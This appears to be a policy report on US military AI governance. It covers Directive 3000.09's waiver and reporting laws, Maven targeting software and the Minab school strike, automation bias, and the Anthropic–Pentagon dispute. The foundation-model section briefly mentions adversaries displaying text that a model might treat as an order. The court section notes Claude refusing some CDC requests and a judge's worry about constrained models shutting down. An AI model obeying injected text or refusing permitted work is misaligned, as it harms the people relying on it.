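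Suppose the drones reach the front on day 35, and a month later the Army adds a camera that can find radars after they switch off. The three officials never approved the original drone, so no earlier approval covers the new version. That version needs a senior review unless the first waiver was broad enough to include it or the Deputy Secretary grants another.

### The two reporting laws

The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone outside it about a waiver. Congress has since added two requirements through its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reported the first while officials were still "tight-lipped" about the reviews.

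The first requirement, section 1066 of the 2025 act (Public Law 118-159), is for the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defence committees an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's online copy of the law, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver, those under review and those that were not approved, with dates for the approvals and waivers.

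The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and the second is due by 31 December 2026. The requirement expires on 31 December 2029. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods" before it, so it should include any waiver granted under the 2012 text, although the Secretary decides which periods are relevant. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 but did not say whether the first report had arrived.

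The second is section 1061 of the 2026 act (Public Law 119-60), which adds a permanent rule to title 10 of the US Code as section 130g. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary must notify the same committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. CustomsMobile's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, a copy of the code checked in May 2026, shows the rule in place, next to an unrelated section also numbered 130g.

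This second law is stronger in several ways. It has no expiry date, and it also covers non-lethal weapons. Unlike the directive, it requires the Pentagon to state how long it expects a waiver to last. However, it does not require the waiver to end after that period, or the Pentagon to notify Congress if the waiver runs longer.

Section 1061 also amended the annual report to require a list of weapons that have received a waiver of "any legal review". Congress apparently worried that the Pentagon might waive legal reviews as well. The amendment does not give the Pentagon that power, and paragraph 2.9.c still requires the review.

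Neither law lets Congress block a waiver. In the example, the Deputy Secretary signs on day 20 and the notice is due by day 50. By then, the drones may have been in combat for 15 days. Both laws call for unclassified documents with an optional classified annex, but neither requires the Pentagon to publish them.

### No public sign of use

There is no public evidence that a Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver, though the Pentagon's 2019 statement on reviews did not rule one out.

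The Pentagon could have granted a waiver without announcing it, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much. In March 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that senators had asked Major General Steve Marks, who heads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, how a US drone called LUCAS uses AI. Marks said he would have to answer in a classified setting. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. If a waiver exists and the Pentagon has complied with the reporting laws, the defence committees should know about it by now.

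### Whether the waiver empties the review

Human Rights Watch (2013) flagged "the possibility of a waiver" in the 2012 text. In its review of the 2023 text, the group calls the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes and urges the Pentagon to limit its use. It is particularly concerned about weapons that target people. The directive allows these after a senior review, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review if another official asks, so such a weapon could be used in war without it.

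Defenders of the waiver usually argue that the review is an extra layer. War on the Rocks describes it as two rounds on top of the checks that all weapons go through, so an autonomous weapon with a waiver still goes through roughly the same process as an ordinary missile. The decision to waive the review also belongs to the Deputy Secretary, who outranks the three under secretaries. Deleting the clause might not achieve much, because the Deputy Secretary approves the directive and could amend it in an emergency.

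This defence is right that the weapon would still have to meet most of the directive's standards. But the senior review is valuable mainly because people outside the service check whether the weapon meets them, and a waiver removes that check when mistakes are most likely. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 lacked communications equipment that was still on its way from the US. Senator Ruben Gallego, in the letter that DefenseScoop obtained, warned that enemies could trigger accidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". He added that the US could lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries after such an accident.

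An emergency waiver is easy to justify for a weapon that has passed its tests and lacks only signatures, but much harder for one that nobody has tested in conditions like those of the war. Paragraph 4.2 doesn't distinguish between them. The reporting laws help, but they only require notice to a few committees after the decision and don't take the weapon out of use.

A better clause would let the Deputy Secretary postpone the review instead of cancelling it. The service could field the drone at once, but the three officials would have to review it within, say, six months or withdraw it. By then they would have records of what it had attacked in combat, which test ranges can't provide.

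## Targeting software and the Maven Smart System

The 2023 directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover most of the software that helps commanders decide what to attack. The main example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. US forces used it to find and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to detect, tag and track objects and people in images from surveillance aircraft and satellites. The Maven Smart System shows such detections on a digital map with other intelligence. It now receives more than 179 data feeds, according to figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

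A user can move a detection into a "workflow", where military leaders consider it as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Stanley said people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems, KTVZ reported. The software also helps staff identify the most important targets and choose weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A commander then decides whether to strike.

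*Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude, which became the subject of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Five thousand a day is about one target every 17 seconds around the clock, and people can presumably examine far fewer than that properly.

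In May 2024 the Pentagon signed its first large contract for the system, worth up to $480 million and initially covering five combatant commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the change was due by the end of September. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. The memo also moved management of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital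 and AI Office.

Becoming a program of record changes how Maven is funded and managed but does not make it a weapon. It may also improve training. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at CSET, told DefenseScoop that Maven had no formalised training because it wasn't a program of record. If she is right, the US went to war with Iran with targeting software in every command but no formal course for its users. Directive 3000.09 would not have allowed that for a weapon, because it requires the services to certify that operators have been trained.

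### How the 2023 text treats such software

Paragraph 1.1.b.(7) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense relies on its dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. Maven contains no weapon, so by itself it is not a weapon system.

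The directive names much of what Maven does, but only as functions of a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the things the weapon may do on its own. The directive therefore applies to a gun turret, including its camera, that finds approaching vehicles and points them out to a gunner, but not to Maven when it points out the same vehicles to an officer.

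The turret would therefore have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and controls. Its developers would also have to use technologies and data sources that the relevant people can understand and audit. The directive imposes none of these requirements on Maven. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles cover all of its AI, in weapons or not, but they are much less specific.

Deleting the exclusion would not require the three senior officials to review Maven, at least as long as people select the targets. Maven would at most be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and those are exempt from the senior review. The practical difference would be in testing, training and design.

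### When software would come into scope

The directive covers software when it is part of a weapon, most clearly in the case of target-recognition software inside a drone. Software in a headquarters is harder to classify, because its coverage depends on how it connects to the weapons and what the officer using it approves. The table applies the 2023 text to four hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Position under the 2023 text |
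|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets, and an officer picks one and orders a crew to attack it | The officer | The software is out of scope |
| An officer picks a target on the screen, and the software sends it to a launcher, which fires | The officer | The launcher is semi-autonomous, and the software is arguably part of it |
| The software picks targets and fires the launcher unless an officer objects | The software | Together they are an operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
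| An officer approves attacks on one type of vehicle, and the software finds the vehicles and fires | The software | Together they are an autonomous weapon |

In the second arrangement, the Pentagon could argue that the weapon doesn't need the software to be self-sufficient, because a crew could type the target into the launcher by hand. This argument gets weaker as crews stop practising the manual method.

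The last two arrangements need the senior review unless an exemption applies. A service should not be able to avoid the review by assessing the launcher and the software separately. It might argue that the launcher is semi-autonomous because it fires only at targets it receives, and that the software is not a weapon, but no person would have selected the targets.

The directive categorizes a weapon by who selects its targets, regardless of how carefully they do so. An officer who approves 300 individual targets in ten minutes has selected each of them, so the weapons that hit them can still be semi-autonomous. The directive limits such haste only by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define.

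Maven may be taking on a larger role in targeting. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that, as a formal programme, it could in theory start to serve as a command platform. Commanders would then be "doing targeting off of it", whereas until now it had generated targets for people to review, a change the official called "a big deal". *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to SecurityWeek, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided that people are confident it will use violence only where they intend.

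According to Just Security, it is unclear where planning agents fall under the directive. An agent that only proposes courses of action seems to be out of scope, however sophisticated it is. An agent that can also carry out the plan would be part of a weapon system if the plan includes firing a weapon.

It is unclear who would submit such a system for review. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which now runs Maven, is not among the organisations that the directive requires to submit weapons. The service that owns the launcher would presumably have to submit the combined system, even though it doesn't control the software.

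### The strikes on Iran

The US and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

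Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. NOTUS adds that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the first day's 1,000 attacks. Neither account shows how many of the targets the software found. Military staffs prepare target lists years ahead, and some of that day's targets probably came from them. That day's average of one target every 86 seconds therefore doesn't mean that an officer had 86 seconds to consider each one.

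Cooper said in a video that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Democracy Now! reported. A strike on the first morning of the war raised doubts about that assurance.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. At least 123 of the dead were children.

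The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had not published its findings by 23 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that investigators had found the US responsible, but the US had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. The fullest account comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. Their account is plausible and detailed, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check it against the findings.

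The first failure was in the data. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the old listing stayed in place for seven more years.

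There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, for example by misclassifying a playground in an image as a parade ground. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the site as a target. But software that ranks targets from a database would recommend a wrongly listed school even if it worked as designed.

It is harder to say whether Maven should have flagged the listing as out of date. Some Central Command staff had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are right, officers were relying on a check that nobody had built. The directive's definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction", so the designers of a weapon would have to guard against such mistaken reliance.

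*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a misleading headline, because the newsletter's own text lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but the person may have approved the strike because the software recommended it.

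Directive 3000.09 covers little of what happened in this case. As far as anyone has reported, the Tomahawks flew where their crews sent them. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous when a person chooses the target. Its testing rules cover the missiles but not the database or software that supplied the target.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software could be good at this, because comparing thousands of old listings with recent pictures is tedious work that people skip. But staff may trust the new check as readily as they earlier assumed, wrongly, that the listings were being checked.

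### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, two months after the strike, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance for how commanders and their staffs choose and attack targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported in June on internal documents it had seen, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates every action. Under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps of the process while a person supervises.

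A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from various operations. A defence official added that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

Both descriptions can be true, and how much changes depends on which steps the AI may start. Letting it request another satellite image would change little. If it can also match a target with a weapon and send a commander the finished proposal, the human role shrinks to accepting or rejecting that proposal. Doctrine doesn't override a directive, so a system that launched weapons on its own would still need the senior review. The 2023 text doesn't limit which steps the software may start before the launch.

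### How well people check a machine's advice

The official assurances all depend on a person's approval. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much "automation bias", whether that means following the advice when it is wrong or failing to notice a problem the machine missed.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed about 3%. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

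Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants changed their answer in most cases where it did. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

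Training may help, though a small amount may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least AI experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

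None of these participants was a targeting officer who had lawyers and colleagues to work with and a career at stake. Holbrook's participants also could not look at the marked images again, which made deferring to the robot more reasonable. A targeting staff may often do better, but the Patriot crews of 2003 were soldiers and made the same kind of mistake, and war adds pressures that a laboratory lacks. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy useful. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that standard tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress and in a hierarchy, and that many language models are optimised for user engagement, which can encourage deference.

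The experiments suggest that an approval is weak evidence that anyone has checked the target. Better information isn't enough either. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and often ignored them. At Minab, the correct information was harder to reach because it was in a separate system that the staff had no particular reason to open. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

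Human approval is a better safeguard when the reviewer has time, a separate source of information and some practice at rejecting recommendations. The Pentagon could test this in exercises by planting outdated or false targets among Maven's recommendations and counting how many the staff reject. A command that caught 95% of them would have good reason to rely on human approval, but one that caught 40% would need another check.

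### Should the software itself count as a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the directive to cover such software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from July 2026, they point out that the existing definition of an autonomous weapon describes what a system does without specifying what it is made of, yet officials still apply it to the drone or missile that explodes. They think the decision to kill is moving into the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and that this software will soon be able to work without an operator.

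Bondar and Mande draw their main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions. A single small attack drone can need three to six people to operate it. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and its Delta software connects them with each other and with sensors. Bondar and Mande conclude that such software is itself the fighting system, and that a definition limited to munitions leaves the most important decisions out of the Pentagon's testing and accountability system.

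Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that "once activated is capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and want the US to start experimenting with autonomy now.

The Pentagon would probably reply that a human still decides. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) similarly argues that human judgment remains central to targeting, although AI has changed how that judgment works.

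The proposed definition covers only software that can engage targets without a person, so this reply doesn't defeat it, but it does show that the definition would change little at present. Bondar and Mande describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not direct thousands of drones in real time. If Maven can't fire anything without a human, it falls outside their definition. Even a hurried approval is a human intervention, so the definition would not have covered the software's part in the Minab strike either.

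The definition would also add little for software that fires weapons by itself, because the software and the launcher together already meet the 2023 definition. It would still be a useful clarification, because it would stop a service from reviewing only the drone and ignoring the program that gives it targets, and make it harder to claim that the two are separate systems.

Another objection is that targeting already has plenty of rules. The law of war applies to every strike, whatever software proposed it. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the Joint Chiefs' 230-page manual on developing targets, which warns that a lack of "due diligence" can have serious strategic consequences. These rules matter more than Directive 3000.09 for deciding whether a building is a lawful target. But they mainly govern the people who choose targets, and requiring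 an officer to check a listing doesn't test whether the software makes stale listings easy to spot. The rules also applied on 28 February but did not prevent the strike on the school.

The objection that Bondar and Mande's definition is too broad is the strongest, mostly because of their own description of its effect. They write that it would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is far wider than software that selects and engages targets by itself. It could include a program that schedules tanker aircraft for a bombing raid, and SAGE, the air-defence system of the 1950s, would also qualify if it counts as an agent. If all such software counted as autonomous weapons, it might need the senior review, and another after every substantial change to its algorithms. Maven would often be delayed awaiting approval, and reviewers would have less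 time for weapons that select their own targets.

The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping the narrow definition for the senior review and adding a separate rule for software that recommends targets. The rule could apply the directive's ordinary standards for semi-autonomous weapons, including realistic testing, certified operators, clear interfaces and auditable data sources, without requiring the three signatures. It would still have to define which software it covers, but "finds, ranks or recommends targets for attack" is much easier to apply than "can lead to a kill".

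Such a rule might not have saved the school in Minab, because Maven's users might still not have seen the 2019 correction. But auditable data sources should at least have shown them how old the military listing was. An officer who saw that would have had a reason to ask for a recent picture.

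## Foundation models and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude, which was reportedly used to help plan the strikes on Iran, is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The 2023 directive refers to AI in many places but never mentions foundation models, language models or generative AI. Like Maven, a foundation model used in a headquarters falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. If a military service builds one into a weapon, the directive applies, but its rules were written for AI in general.

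This gap became a practical problem in early 2026. Anthropic did not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed any lawful use, which would leave such limits to the law and Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09.

### A foundation model inside a weapon

The Army's attack drone would still need the senior review if the Army replaced its radar library with a foundation model that used camera images, radio signals and the officer's written order to select targets. If the model only guided the drone to a truck that an operator had marked, the drone would be exempt from the review, but not from the directive's rules on testing and AI.

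Those rules include the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which paragraph 1.2.f sets out in full. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

To be "responsible", Pentagon personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the AI's development, deployment and use. The Army can do this for deployment and use, but development is harder because a private company trained the model, probably not for use in a drone. The Army can answer for choosing the model, but it had little say in how the company made it.

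The "equitable" principle calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. If the Army trained its own image recogniser, it could correct a bias by adding more pictures of civilian radars to the training data, but with a ready-made foundation model it would mostly have to look for bias in the model's decisions.

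The "traceable" principle is the hardest for a foundation model to meet. It requires auditable methods, data sources and design procedures, and paragraph 1.2.a.(2)(c) adds that the relevant personnel must be able to explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. AI companies rarely disclose all their training data, and even their own researchers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. The Pentagon has described Claude as a "black box", and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The senior approvers could accept detailed records of what the model did in place of an explanation, but those records would not show why the model did it.

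To be "reliable", AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and pass tests for those uses throughout its life. Foundation models are attractive because they have no single use. The Army could satisfy the principle by defining the drone's task narrowly, for example as attacking three models of radar in open desert, and testing it for that. But the model would keep its other abilities, and an unusual scene or a badly worded order might trigger them. Narrowing the task also gives the Army less reason to choose a general model over a small specialised one.

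The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A foundation model is as easy to switch off as the drone's original software, but its mistakes are harder to detect because it can fail in more ways than anyone will think to monitor.

The testing rules raise further difficulties. Section 3 requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". According to the court order, testers now evaluate Claude by giving it prompts that mimic real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human responses. This is a reasonable way to test an office assistant, but an enemy would look for inputs the testers never tried, perhaps text displayed so that the model might treat it as an order.

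The requirement for rapid reprogramming is also hard to meet, because Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The replacement would probably differ enough from the approved model to need both rounds of senior review again. The Army could keep the old model, which doesn't change on its own, but the Army would miss any improvements.

It could also rewrite the model's instructions without changing the model. This would be fast and might count as reprogramming, but one new sentence in the instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably. A substantial change to the "system algorithms" triggers a new review, and it is unclear whether those algorithms include written instructions.

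None of these problems amounts to a ban, because the principles rely on words such as "appropriate", which three officials who wanted the weapon could probably interpret loosely.

### Whether the AI principles are still in force

The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for applying them, followed in June 2022. There is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon has cancelled either document. The Department of the Air Force lists the pathway on its website, but this is weak evidence that it remains in force because web pages often stay online after the policies they describe have ended.

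The Pentagon's leaders have become less enthusiastic about restraints on AI. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a subsection on "responsible AI" whose title included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Liang took one of the strategy's orders to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

The 2020 memo's survival matters less for weapons, because the directive reproduces the principles and would require weapons to follow them until someone changed it. The pathway is more vulnerable because the directive only cites it. The services must use "robust AI" in their weapons, and the directive relies on the pathway to define that term, so cancelling the pathway would leave the requirement without a definition.

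The January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Read literally, this power extends to Directive 3000.09, so the board could waive the AI principles for a weapon, and perhaps the senior review, without going to the Deputy Secretary. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended that. If he did, the Pentagon might argue that it need not tell Congress, because the notification law covers waivers issued under Directive 3000.09 or its successor.

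### Why the 2023 text is silent

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, eight weeks before the revised directive took effect. Horowitz's team had started work earlier that year, so most of the drafting was probably finished. The timing only partly explains why the directive doesn't address foundation models, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. It also doesn't explain why the Pentagon, which could have amended the directive at any time, left it unchanged for the next three years.

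Horowitz told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technologies. This works well for classification because the directive sorts weapons by what they do. A definition that named particular technologies would have become outdated.

The standards that follow from the classification fit foundation models less well, because "well-defined uses" and explainable data sources make sense for software built to do one job. The directive leaves the details of AI testing to guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Officer, so the Pentagon could write tests for foundation models without changing the directive. But better tests would not help with models outside weapons, where the Pentagon mostly seems to use them.

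The other likely reason is that the Pentagon dealt with general AI policy elsewhere. When Hicks approved the directive, the principles and the pathway already covered all of the department's AI, and a weapons directive had no obvious need to repeat the work. More documents followed:

- **October 2023:** President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The Pentagon released its own strategy for adopting AI immediately afterwards.
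- **October 2024:** Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which the executive order had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* covered the government's use of AI models, especially in national security systems, and aimed to protect human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety.
- **January 2025:** Trump revoked the executive order.
- **June 2026:** Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

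NSPM-11 replaces the old rules with some new ones. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and gives officials 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems and 120 days to write standard testing methods. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it does not require anyone to be able to explain how the AI works.

This third explanation is the most convincing for 2023. It also shows that the arrangement is weak, since a new president could remove the rules for foundation models with one sentence. Contracts could also set limits, and the government could not rewrite them alone.

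### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

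The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in place.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In that post, Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

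On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials in his AI strategy memo to include "any lawful use" language (Department of War, 2026).

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a lawful use could still be harmful. He told Michael in an email on 15 January that Anthropic had based the proposals on its knowledge of its models and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The company also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

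On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

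Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The Pentagon's measures

President Trump replied on social media the next afternoon, before the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and others would have up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He called the company's stance an attempt to "seize veto power" over military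 operations.

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also objected to Anthropic's increasingly hostile statements to the press. That same morning, he had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

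Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. His objection to that proposal was fair, since a commander can't reasonably be expected to phone a supplier during a battle. But the proposal concerned exceptions to the two limits, and the court record contained no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over anything else.

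### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. The company had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She struck down the designation under that law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

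The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

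The two courts applied different laws and focused on different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage Claude, for which there was very little evidence. Katsas worried that a model with built-in limits might fail when soldiers needed it. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the two limits in the Pentagon's terms were contractual, so deleting them would not have changed how the model behaved.

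Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation in the Washington case stands and can keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

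### OpenAI's contract cites the directive

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including one against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The prohibition in the contract language the company published is narrower. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

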